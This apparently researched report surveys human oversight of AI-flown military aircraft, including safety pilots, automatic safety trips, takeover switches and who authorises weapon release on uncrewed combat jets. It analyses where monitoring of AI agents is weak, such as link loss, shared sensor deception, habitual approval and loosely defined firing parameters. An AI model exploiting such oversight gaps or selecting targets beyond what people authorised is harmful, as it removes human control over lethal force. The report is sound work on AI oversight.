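# Human oversight of AI-flown military aircraft and the role of the pilot-observer

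## Who can oversee an aircraft flown by AI, and from where?

In an AI-flown military aircraft, software chooses the manoeuvres during flight. Some carry a pilot who watches and can take over. Others carry nobody, and people direct them from another aircraft or from the ground. Most flights so far have been tests, but air forces are also buying uncrewed combat jets of this kind. Governments disagree about how involved a human should be in deciding what these jets attack.

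In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then the civilian head of the US Air Force, spent an hour in the front seat of the X-62A VISTA, an experimental F-16, while software flew it through simulated air combat over Edwards Air Force Base in California. Task & Purpose reported manoeuvres of up to 5G, five times the force of gravity. A safety pilot sat behind Kendall, ready to take control if the software went wrong. Neither of them touched the controls during several runs against an adversary aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. By July 2026 an AI agent was also flying a modified version of a standard F-16 in Florida under the VENOM programme, according to DARPA (2026), the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The pilot in the cockpit monitored the agent and could return the jet to human control with a switch.

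That pilot could resume flying the jet at any moment. The switch does not determine who would choose where such a jet goes in a war or what it shoots at.

### Flying, mission and weapon

In Aerospace America, Caitlin Lee and co-authors define autonomy as a machine's degree of independence from human control. A combat aircraft can be independent in several respects, which public debate tends to treat as one. *Flight autonomy* concerns how the aircraft manoeuvres, such as when it turns, climbs or slows down. *Mission autonomy* concerns where it goes and what it looks for, and *weapon autonomy* concerns what it attacks.

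Manufacturers distinguish flight autonomy from mission autonomy slightly differently from this report, which counts every choice of manoeuvre, including dogfighting, as flight autonomy. The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets designed to fight alongside crewed fighters under human direction. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026), CCA builders use "flight autonomy" only for software that takes off, keeps to a flight path and lands. They use "mission autonomy" for software that turns a pilot's basic direction into complex action, such as rerouting around a no-fly zone. Much manoeuvring therefore counts as mission autonomy under their definitions.

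A different company supplies the mission software for each of the two CCA designs. In *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center describes flight tests of both combinations as proof that mission software can be separated from a particular airframe. Two jets of the same type could therefore leave quite different decisions to software, so knowing the aircraft type isn't enough to know what its supervisor must oversee.

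An aircraft can also have high autonomy of one kind and low autonomy of another. In the VENOM flights, software flew the aircraft, and DARPA's announcement describes no weapon use. Lockheed Martin announced a nearly opposite test in February 2026, in which a pilot flew an F-35 while an AI model analysed data about the surroundings and suggested potential targets, according to Defense News' *Lockheed debuts AI on F-35 fighter jet to identify targets* (2026). The company called it the first time a tactical AI model had independently suggested a combat target to a fighter pilot. In Saab's recent trials, an AI agent flew a Gripen E, an operational fighter, through combat scenarios beyond visual range (too far for pilots to see their opponent), according to Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*. Tactics at that range involve more than handling the aircraft, so the trials combined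 high flight autonomy with some mission autonomy.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue for this sort of separation across the whole military field. They say critics and regulators should name the system and its use, because a criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. For example, a worry that the F-35's target suggestions are unreliable is not by itself a reason to object to an agent flying the F-16. Nor would a good flying record for that agent show that the target suggestions are reliable.

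### Agents, autopilots and remote control

An ordinary autopilot also moves the controls by itself, but it follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. The pilot sets a heading and an altitude, and the autopilot holds them. Much drone automation works the same way. The US Army's MQ-1C Gray Eagle, for example, takes off and lands automatically, and Lee and co-authors note that predictable, preprogrammed behaviour is enough for such tasks.

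An AI agent chooses each action based on what it senses and what it has learned. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent flies many simulated missions and is rewarded for good outcomes and penalized for bad ones. Saab's agents accumulate millions of simulated flight hours. Because no one writes rules for particular turns, a turn can't be checked against a rule to see whether it was a mistake.

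Search (2026), a test pilot, gives a small example of the difference in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, an essay for War on the Rocks. On the first live flight of the CCA programme's shared autonomy software on one of these aircraft, the agent had to hold an altitude and an airspeed inside a defined area of the map, which meant deciding for itself which way to turn. This would have been easy for a human or an autopilot. The agent turned inappropriately, and Search, whose job was to override it if necessary, commanded a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision.

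When an autopilot departs from its expected path, something has broken, but a supervisor has to judge an agent's departure on its merits. For example, if a patrol area loses one corner, a human pilot adjusts the route and thinks little of it, whereas an agent may start cutting across to cover more ground, which might be a better patrol or a hazard. Search does not conclude that supervisors should treat every such surprise as a fault, but it says that no current guidance teaches anyone how to judge them.

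Remote piloting differs from both arrangements in that a person on the ground flies the aircraft continuously over a data link, as crews in Nevada flew Predator drones over Afghanistan. If the link fails, the aircraft follows its *lost-link behaviour*, a fixed set of actions that people approved beforehand. Lee and co-authors think remote piloting is unworkable for air combat because even a brief break in the link could make the mission fail. An AI-flown aircraft can keep manoeuvring without a link, but a person has to decide before the link fails whether it should also continue its mission or keep its weapons live.

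### The steps of an attack

Military doctrine divides an air attack more finely, but six steps are enough to show where a person can come in:

1. Find: detect something that might be a target.
2. Identify: work out what it is and whose side it is on.
3. Decide: choose whether to attack it, and with what.
4. Authorise: give permission to fire.
5. Fire: release the weapon.
6. Assess: establish what the weapon hit and whether to attack again.

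Different people often handled different steps in firing a weapon long before AI, and they still do. A Royal Navy helicopter observer, the crew member who runs the sensors and weapons, told South West Farmer that the principal warfare officer, on a ship, decides whether to drop a torpedo. The observer then gets the helicopter into position and presses the button. The officer on the ship has *weapon release authority*, the right to order or permit a weapon to be fired, which a named person holds under rules of engagement.

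The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" make sense when they describe one step at a time. A human is *in the loop* at a step if the system cannot carry it out until a person approves. A human is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* if the system acts and nobody can stop it. Lee and co-authors use the terms in roughly this way. They write that a drone on passive surveillance might need only a person on the loop, but one with air-to-air missiles will need a person in the loop to approve their release. A single aircraft could do both jobs in one flight, with its supervisor on the loop for surveillance and in the loop for missile release.

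Writers contradict each other when they apply the phrases to whole aircraft. DARPA describes the F-16 flights as "human-on-the-loop", while *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) describes the same cockpit and switch as "human-in-the-loop". DARPA's term describes the flying better, since nobody approves each turn, but neither term establishes how weapons are overseen.

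Official language can be even vaguer. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A, one of the two CCA designs, fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target. Air Force Materiel Command said the test emphasised "the retention of human oversight for weapon release", which could mean either that a person had to approve the shot or only that a person could have stopped it.

The steps also separate AI-flown aircraft from *autonomous weapon systems*, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That definition concerns deciding, authorising and firing. An AI-flown jet is therefore not an autonomous weapon system if it fires only at targets a person has selected, while a jet flown by a human could carry a weapon that is one.

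Keeping a pilot in the loop at one step does not protect against errors at an earlier one, so a pilot who approves every shot can still shoot down a wrongly identified aircraft. Modern air combat usually happens beyond visual range, as Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) points out, so pilots depend on sensors to tell friend from foe and on software to make the readings intelligible. In the F-35 test, the pilot kept the decision to fire, but the software helped identify the targets. Defense News quotes a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which warned that data on some adversaries may be scarce and that some are skilled at deception.

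### Where the person can be

Humans can begin limiting an AI-flown aircraft before it takes off. On 10 September 2026 the US Navy demonstrated a mission planning system for this at a sea range in California, using an MQ-20 Avenger drone in place of a future autonomous aircraft. Planners set the aircraft's role, timing, authorities and limitations, and the system translated them into a form the aircraft could execute, according to AVweb's *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* (2026). At this stage a commander sees intelligence and forecasts, and later the results. The commander can change any part of the plan until the aircraft leaves. After that, the commander can intervene only through a link to the aircraft or a supervisor who has one, and the limits have to hold in circumstances that nobody may have foreseen.

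A supervisor at a control station, on the ground or aboard a larger aircraft such as a tanker, can change the task, veto an action or recall the aircraft during the flight, as long as the link lasts. In February 2026 a ground operator gave a YFQ-42A, the other CCA design, various commands over more than four hours, and the mission software determined how to carry them out. The supervisor sees only what the aircraft and the wider network transmit, though this may be more than any one pilot could see. The think tank CSIS, in *Cockpit or Command Center?*, asks whether such jets should answer only to a nearby pilot or also to the command centres that run an air campaign.

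A pilot flying near the drone has a shorter link to it and a direct view of part of the fight. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 from a tablet, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). A year later another F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical commands while its software chose the manoeuvres, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. This supervisor can redirect the drone or call off its task but cannot take over its controls, and must also fly their own aircraft. But *Clarity and Consequence*, a legal analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, argues that if uncrewed wingmen go ahead and draw the enemy's fire, the pilot behind them is not busy dodging missiles and has time to compare sensor readings and check for civilians.

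A person aboard the AI-flown aircraft can read the instruments, see outside and feel the manoeuvre, without relying on a link that an enemy could jam. That person can change the AI's task as far as the cockpit allows, and stop the AI by taking the controls. The weakness is that hard manoeuvres can make a pilot lose consciousness. Lieutenant Colonel Rafael Ichaso, in the Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), asks whether the AI should then use weapons by itself.

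One flight can involve people in all these places, and the person closest to the aircraft need not be the one who authorizes weapon release. The software does not determine where the overseer must be, either. Saab says its agents can support a pilot in the cockpit or fly an uncrewed aircraft.

### The term "pilot-observer"

*Pilot-observer* is a working term for a qualified pilot aboard an AI-flown aircraft who monitors and directs it and can take over, but does not normally fly it. A safety pilot is a pilot-observer on a test flight whose job is to take control if the software goes wrong. No air force appears to use "pilot-observer" as an official title for this role.

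The nearest official usage to "pilot-observer" is naval, and naval observers do much more than watch. An observer in the Royal Navy's helicopters navigates, operates the sensors and controls the weapons while someone else flies, according to the Royal Navy's *Aircrew Officer Observer*. Another of its recruiting pages, *Warfare Officer Professional (Aviation)*, uses the phrase "Pilot/Observer", but the slash separates two jobs. In New Zealand's navy, the observer is the aircraft's mission commander, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Flight operations*, and the force's fuller description of the role includes guiding the pilot on where to position the helicopter. This division of labour dates back at least to the First World War. *„Schneid, Takt und gute Nerven“* (Kehrt, 2005), a history of German military flying from 1914 to 1918, treats the pilot and observer together as the basic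 working unit at a time when the main task was reconnaissance.

When software flies the aircraft, the person aboard is left with work much like the naval observer's. DARPA planned a similar role for the pilot in its Air Combat Evolution programme, which produced the X-62A dogfights. In Ichaso's summary of the plan, the pilot would trust the AI to control the aircraft and would choose the engagement strategy, targets and weapons. But Ichaso found it difficult to imagine a human managing an air battle as a passenger.

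## What does the pilot aboard an AI-flown test aircraft do?

So far, the pilots aboard AI-flown fighters have taken off, flown to where the test was to begin, started the software and watched it fly. Then they have taken back the controls and landed. While the software was flying, their job was to stop it if it endangered the aircraft, which is a smaller job than managing an air battle. It is hard to find out how often they had to stop it, because test programmes publish their flights and successes much more readily than their takeovers.

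### From a simulator to the X-62A

The first well-known contest between an AI agent and a fighter pilot took place in a simulator. Eight teams entered agents in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament of one-on-one dogfights, and in the final in August 2020 Heron Systems' agent beat an experienced human pilot 5–0. DARPA started with dogfighting because pilots have to master its manoeuvres before moving on to missions such as escorting other aircraft, according to a paper by one of the competing teams, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021).

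DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme then put agents of this kind into a real jet. The agents had consistently beaten human pilots in ACE's simulations, but these had no rules against overloading the aircraft until it broke. Engineers added such rules before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

The jet was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that has been used since the 1990s to imitate other aircraft. Engineers can make it handle like a business jet or a transport by loading different control laws. It was well suited to testing unproven AI because it could already disengage an experimental control system in mid-air and return to flying like an F-16.

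Of the two people aboard, only the one in the back seat has to be a pilot-observer. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023) describes this person as a specially trained F-16 instructor pilot, one of only three people qualified to fly the aircraft at the time. The person in the front seat is usually an engineer or someone who oversees the autonomy, and must pass a flight physical but doesn't need a flying qualification.

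To hand over control to the AI, the pilot first flies to the right altitude and speed. The person in the front seat loads a simulated set of aircraft controls, and the pilot engages it. The person in front then loads an agent from a tablet, and a button in the cockpit gives the agent control of the aircraft. The pilot can shut everything off at any point, which restores the normal F-16 controls.

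The X-62A can also take control away from the agent without waiting for the pilot. A system from the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft nears one, a *safety trip* disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot, who receives an aircraft that is already recovering. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School and a safety pilot on ACE, called this "disconcerting", because things still seem to be going wrong at first and only slowly get better.

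Engineers call this kind of automatic override run-time assurance, and it also works when a human is flying. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five X-62A flights in which a human pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits while software kept the aircraft within them.

Gray said that because of the safety trips, every AI flight counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. Chris Cotting, then the school's director of research, told Breaking Defense that having someone aboard who can retake control also allows more frequent tests. On 9 December 2022, the X-62A flew with one AI system and, less than two hours later, took off again with a completely different one.

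Much of the protection comes from planning. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a flight test of neural-network control, calls the safety pilot "the last line of safety". But its plan also has a human fly the aircraft into and out of the test range, and engineers script or at least plan every scenario and evaluate it in simulation first. The analysis covers only a proof-of-concept flight and notes that an operational system would require more.

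### The dogfights against a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A flew its first dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The AI agents began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and then flew nose to nose with the other jet, coming as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said they did not have to on the flights leading up to the dogfights either. On those flights, two pilots switched between agents to compare their performance.

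Zero takeovers is a good record, but it counts only the times a pilot chose to disengage the agent. Safety trips also end with the pilot flying, and Kohler gives no figure for those. Gray's description of a trip suggests that they happen, though perhaps on other kinds of X-62A flight. The number of dogfights is also missing, and the number of flights is unclear because Kohler counts 21 in all, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 before the dogfights began.

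The agents also had help keeping track of the opponent, one of the hardest parts of a dogfight. According to The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*, both aircraft carried pods that sent data about the F-16's position and movement to the X-62A. Hefron pointed out that this data still contained some noise, unlike data in a simulation. Because of the pods, the pilot aboard was unlikely to face an agent that had lost its opponent. Supervisors of a real combat aircraft would have to expect that failure, because an enemy would not send this data.

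The crews influenced how the agents flew, partly through feedback after landing. On early flights, pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to the distance from the target, and engineers built it into the training. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports an immediate improvement in precision and safety, though the company supplied some of the software and has an interest in saying so. An agent can stay within every limit that engineers wrote down and still fly in a way that an experienced pilot recognises as bad. At this stage of development, noticing that may matter more than being ready to disengage the AI.

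Hefron declined to reveal who won the dogfights because the results are classified.

### What Kendall said about weapons

On the flight of 2 May 2024, in the same aircraft, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall controlled when the AI took over, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Three versions of the AI flew in about 10 to 12 situations against an F-16 whose pilot had 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, and could simulate shots with short-range missiles or the gun. Kendall called it "roughly an even fight" and thought a less experienced pilot would have done worse than the AI.

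After landing, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the AI "with the ability to decide whether or not to launch weapons", according to AP's *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride*. The quoted words are AP's paraphrase, which leaves open how much Kendall would have delegated. Deciding whether to launch could include choosing what to attack, or it could mean only choosing when to fire at an aircraft that a person had already picked out, which would delegate much less to the AI.

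Six days later, at a conference in Washington, Kendall emphasised that the AI was not yet ready to deploy. Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight* (2024) quotes him as saying that "human beings are still responsible for creating, testing and putting those machines out". Kendall said the United States still had to figure out how to hold those people accountable. This is consistent with his earlier remark, since one can trust a machine with a decision and still blame a person for the result, but it shows that his position was more cautious than the AP paraphrase alone suggests.

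The flight could not have shown much about whether to trust the AI with weapons, because the agents manoeuvred for position against one known opponent and had nothing real to fire. A spokesman for the test wing later said that in the 2024 tests human operators had locked onto the targets while the AI flew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Kendall saw the AI fly well and was willing to trust it with a decision about using weapons, although it had not had to make one.

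### Have Remy: dodging a missile

In later tests on the X-62A, the agents had narrower tasks. In Have Remy, which flew in the autumn of 2025, they had to evade a missile. Students at the Test Pilot School developed the agents with Lockheed Martin and trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, to help them cope with differences between the simulations and real flight. At least five agents flew on the aircraft, over about half a dozen flights.

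The crew took off manually, chose a scenario and an agent, and then "hit 'go' on the tablet", as Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot who took part, told Aerospace America. The agent then tried to dodge a missile simulated in software. Once it succeeded, failed or exceeded a safety limit, the crew took the controls and either landed or set up the next run.

Taking over was thus a routine part of Have Remy, not a sign of failure. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points. If each of those was a separate run, the crews handed control to the agent and took it back over a hundred times, which is decent evidence that the handover works. The share of runs that ended because the agent exceeded a safety limit would be more informative, but neither Lockheed Martin nor the participants gave it.

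Some of the flying surprised the people aboard. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer who sat in the front seat, recalled an agent that turned left by banking right and pushing, whereas a fighter pilot would normally bank left and pull. The crew floated out of their seats, and the aircraft then went into a dive. Wu said the agents sometimes did things that a fighter pilot would not recognise as a traditional way to evade a missile.

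As with the patrol route in Search's essay, such a manoeuvre might be a mistake or an improvement. The participants mainly wanted to know whether the agents would fly in reality as they had in simulation, and concluded that they did. They did not judge the manoeuvres by counting misses, since in some scenarios no aircraft could have escaped. Lockheed Martin was also testing monitoring software that measured how closely an agent's real flying matched its simulated flying. This could help a crew notice that an agent had drifted from its training, but not judge whether the trained behaviour was any good.

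OJ Sanchez, who then ran Lockheed's Skunk Works division, told reporters that the pilot "didn't have to do anything", according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). That is true of the evasive manoeuvre. But the crew had picked the scenario and started the agent, so they knew, as a pilot in a war would not, that a missile was coming and roughly what the aircraft would do about it.

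### Have Heat: finding the target

In the Have Heat flights of April 2026, software had a larger part in finding the target, and this time the AI itself locked on. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that crewed Air Force fighters already use. An AI agent used the sensor's data to steer the jet into position to intercept a T-38, a crewed jet trainer. It did so 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

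Have Heat closed one of the gaps between these tests and war by adding a real-world sensor. A year earlier, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, had listed what the X-62A lacked: real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air-to-air combat. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Have Heat added any of the other three.

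The accounts also include very little about the humans. A photograph caption in The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) identifies the two people who left for a flight on 16 April as Rachel Kinard, the school's director of research, and Lieutenant Colonel Philip Downing, who commands a flight test squadron. Lockheed Martin and the Air Force did not say what the crews did during the intercepts or how often they took over. They also did not say how many intercepts the agents attempted, so the 27 successes do not yield a success rate.

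Someone supervising such a system has the new problem of checking that it has locked onto the right aircraft. This was probably easy on a planned test flight where the assigned target was a T-38.

Kohler says in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in a parallel project called Have Holidays, the school tested safety rules intended to keep an agent within limits set by its users. The Air Force expects to finish installing the X-62A's next upgrade, a radar, by the end of 2026 and to resume more elaborate tests in early 2027.

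### VENOM: a switch in a standard F-16

The X-62A is a one-of-a-kind aircraft, and its safety trips come from decades of work on it. The VENOM programme fits six standard F-16s with a kit that lets an AI agent fly them. The modified F-16s began flying in June 2026, at first only to check that they worked safely, and an agent first took control in July. On that flight a test pilot took off, gave control to the AI and later took it back to land, according to Aerospace America.

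DARPA and The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) describe the connections in outline:

1. The kit links the agent to the aircraft's mission systems, so the agent works with what the jet's own sensors pick up.
2. The agent chooses a manoeuvre and sends commands for it through the kit.
3. The F-16's flight control computer moves the control surfaces. It does this for a human pilot too, since the stick in an F-16 only sends signals to the computer.
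4. An auto-throttle, which is new to the aircraft, sets the engine's thrust.
5. Built-in limits are supposed to stop the agent from taking the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads that it can safely stand.

An F-16 pilot normally sets the thrust by hand. Without the auto-throttle, software could have steered the jet but not controlled its energy, and a pilot would have had to share the flying. King, in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, describes the auto-throttle as a physical change to the aircraft. The jet's core software stayed the same.

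A switch lets the pilot choose between flying the aircraft as an ordinary F-16 and letting the AI agent's commands control it. Lieutenant Colonel Joe Gagnon, then commander of one of the test squadrons, said in 2024 that the pilot can also start and stop particular algorithms. Presumably, the pilot can sometimes stop one thing the software is doing without taking control of the whole aircraft.

The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* describes a solo test pilot who monitors the agent and makes sure the flight meets its test objectives. The solo pilot has to work the tablet and watch the flying, tasks that two people could divide on the X-62A. This is closer to what a pilot-observer in a single-seat fighter would face. In announcing the flights, DARPA and the Air Force neither mentioned nor ruled out any unplanned takeover.

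### What AIR will test next

VENOM aircraft are the testbed for DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR), which focuses on combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme until July 2026, told Aerospace America that the AI agents would follow much the same syllabus as human pilots. They will start with dogfighting, then move to one-against-one fights at increasing distances, and then to two against two, where an agent must communicate with a wingman, stay out of its way and divide up the targets. The last stage is four against four, in which a new human pilot may need one to two years to become proficient. The agents will also eventually face electronic warfare and use simulated weapons.

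The agents will have the same sensors and the same gaps in their knowledge as human pilots in these jets. Valpiani called this a "sea change" because, he said, all earlier DARPA and Air Force research on AI air combat had used some kind of simulation in place of what a pilot really experiences. His claim is a little too broad, since Have Heat had used a live sensor against a live aircraft three months earlier, but it accurately describes the ACE dogfights.

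AIR should make the safety pilot's job harder. In a one-against-one dogfight, the pilot can see the opponent and judge the geometry. Beyond visual range, the pilot relies on the same sensor data as the agent, so a jammer that deceives the sensors may deceive both. The programme might therefore produce the first good evidence on whether a person in the cockpit catches such errors, if DARPA records and publishes the takeovers. That is not its stated purpose, though, and DARPA plans to pass the agents on to the CCA programme, whose jets will carry no pilot.

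### Sweden's Gripen trials

Sweden tested AI in beyond-visual-range combat against a live opponent earlier. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Saab flew a Gripen E three times with Centaur, an AI agent made by the German defence company Helsing. On the third flight, Centaur flew against a crewed Gripen D using targeting data from the Gripen E's sensors, according to The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. AIN's *Sweden Demonstrates AI Air Combat* (2025) reports that Saab varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and also tried the engagements without help from command and control.

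The pilot handed the aircraft to Centaur, which manoeuvred into a firing position and then cued the pilot to fire a simulated missile. This divided the work more specifically than most of the American tests did, and it put the human in the loop at the firing step. How much the pilot contributes at that step depends on what they know when the cue arrives. A pilot who has followed the whole engagement can refuse a bad shot, but one who has not may have only the cue and a few seconds in which to judge it. The three flights did not test how much this affects the pilot's decision, and Saab's announcement did not include the number of refused cues or takeovers.

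Business Standard reports that a safety pilot was aboard. The Gripen E has one seat, so the same pilot must have both guarded against bad flying and received the cue to fire. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and a former fighter pilot, would not predict whether a human or the AI would win, but he expected that pilots who still have a chance of winning would soon lose it.

In 2026 Saab flew its own agent on the Gripen E, again beyond visual range. Airforce Technology reports that the company needed no dedicated experimental aircraft, because the Gripen E's design allows new software to go straight onto an operational type. Saab said much more about how it trains its agents than about what the pilot did while one was flying.

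### Flying safely and shooting lawfully

None of these programmes has reported an AI agent firing a live weapon. The tests give good evidence that a pilot can hand control of a fighter to software and take it back, and that the software can fly demanding manoeuvres without wrecking the aircraft. They give much weaker evidence about oversight of an attack. Flying with live missiles would only partly remedy that.

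One difficulty is that the safety pilot has been monitoring altitude, load and distance from another jet, not judging whether the contact ahead is an enemy fighter or an airliner. Those quantities are measurable, so engineers could write down more than 200 limits for the X-62A and let a computer enforce them. Identifying a contact is a different sort of problem, and a pilot can be excellent at monitoring flight limits without having had any practice at it.

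Stopping the AI also had only minor consequences in all of these tests. If a Have Remy crew took over too early, they lost a run. With a real missile behind them, a pilot would have had to guess whether interrupting that strange left turn would save the aircraft from a blunder or ruin its escape. Similarly, if a pilot hesitates over a Centaur cue to shoot in a trial, Saab loses a data point, whereas in combat the other aircraft may fire first.

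The Air Force still expects people to be at least on the loop for its CCA jets, especially to authorise lethal attacks, according to The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'*. F-22 pilots will probably be the first to direct those jets from the air.

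## How do people command uncrewed combat aircraft in flight?

Nobody is aboard an uncrewed combat jet to take over the controls, so a supervisor can direct or correct it only with short orders, such as to patrol an area or attack a particular aircraft. Good supervision therefore depends on which orders the jet accepts and what it reports back. Published accounts describe the orders in some detail but contain almost nothing about the reports.

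### The two CCA prototypes

General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury followed in October. Air Force officials expect jets like these to carry extra missiles for crewed fighters, jam enemy electronics and scout ahead, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026).

The YFQ-44A taxis, takes off, follows a mission plan and lands by itself. Air Force Times quotes Jason Levin, an Anduril executive, as saying "there is no operator with a stick and throttle". Levin describes the operator as "on the loop". The YFQ-42A flew in much the same way under a ground operator in February 2026.

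"On the loop" fairly describes how people oversee the flying and much of the mission, but not how they oversee the weapons. SETA's *Next in Aerial Autonomous Weapons*, an opinion article from a Turkish think tank, lists weapons targeting among the tasks the YFQ-44A can manage independently. But the US Air Force requires a person to decide on every weapon release. Its rule is the better guide to how the jets are meant to fight, because the Air Force will operate them.

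### A sortie from laptop to landing

The fullest public account of a CCA sortie comes from an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in April 2026. Airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use these jets in combat, ran YFQ-44A flights from a simulated forward base. Their commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, said a "warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" controlled every flight, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The jet carried only inert missiles, so the firing step described below comes from a later test.

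The airmen checked the aircraft and loaded the missiles. They then used a ruggedized laptop to upload a mission plan and start the automatic taxi and take-off, according to TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test*. They could use the same laptop to send the jet new tasks in flight.

Anduril did not list those tasks, but a test in February 2026 gives an idea of them. The test used an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet that often stands in for CCA. EDR Magazine's *GA-ASI and USAF demonstrate manned-unmanned teaming with F-22 and MQ-20* reports that an F-22 pilot ordered it to perform tactical manoeuvres, adjust its waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and engage a simulated airborne threat.

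Orders to uncrewed combat aircraft vary widely in how much they leave the software to decide. When the order is to fly to a waypoint, a place on the map, a supervisor can easily see whether the jet is heading there. An order to fly a combat air patrol leaves the software to decide how to cover the area, and an order to engage a threat leaves it to decide most of how to fight. The less an order specifies, the more the supervisor has to know about how the software will interpret it.

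The jet also sends messages back. EDR Magazine reports that the MQ-20 and the F-22 exchanged messages but doesn't describe their contents. A supervisor would presumably want at least the jet's position, fuel, weapons and current task, and the contact it has picked as its target. Without knowing the task and target, a supervisor might not notice a misinterpreted order until the jet had acted on it.

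A YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile in July 2026. Anduril's Mark Shushnar told Breaking Defense that the company's software received a target track, a continuously updated record of where a target is and where it is going. An operator then tasked the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired.

In this account, the operator ordered an attack and the jet carried out the order. A jet could instead propose a target and wait for approval. That would also keep a person in the loop, but the job would be different. An operator needs a reason to order an attack, but one who approves proposals all day can start approving them out of habit.

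The jet lands automatically at the end of a sortie. The airmen at Edwards then used the laptop to collect the jet's data and run checks, and prepared it to fly again.

### The order to fire

The U.S. Air Force's fuller statement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, says the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". This settles whether a person had to approve the July shot, which Air Force Materiel Command's phrase "human oversight for weapon release" had left open.

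In the same release, General Dale White, who oversees the military's most important weapon programmes, says these jets can execute the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person picks the target and the jet does the rest, such as getting into position and choosing when to launch. The July test seems to have worked this way.

But "parameters" could be much looser. Suppose a pilot told the jet to fire at any aircraft that crossed a certain line in the next ten minutes. A human would still have made a decision, but the jet would select the target, so it would count as an autonomous weapon system. The release does not say how loose the parameters may be, which matters more than whether a human was involved, since a human is involved in both cases.

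The release also does not give the operator's rank or post. The operator might hold weapon release authority personally, or might pass on permission from a commander, as the Royal Navy's helicopter observers do. The release says that the operator keeps command of the jet "at all times", which could be true only while the data link works.

### Live shots by uncrewed jets

Uncrewed jets in three countries have fired air-to-air missiles in tests since late 2025. The public record on who authorised the shots is uneven:

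| Aircraft | Date | Target | Who authorised the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma (Turkey) | November 2025 | Target drone | Not clear from public accounts |
| MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Australia) | December 2025 | Target drone | Operator aboard an E-7A command aircraft |
| YFQ-44A (US) | July 2026 | Digital target | Human operator, probably on the ground |
| YFQ-42A (US) | November 2026 | Digital target | Human operator, location not given |

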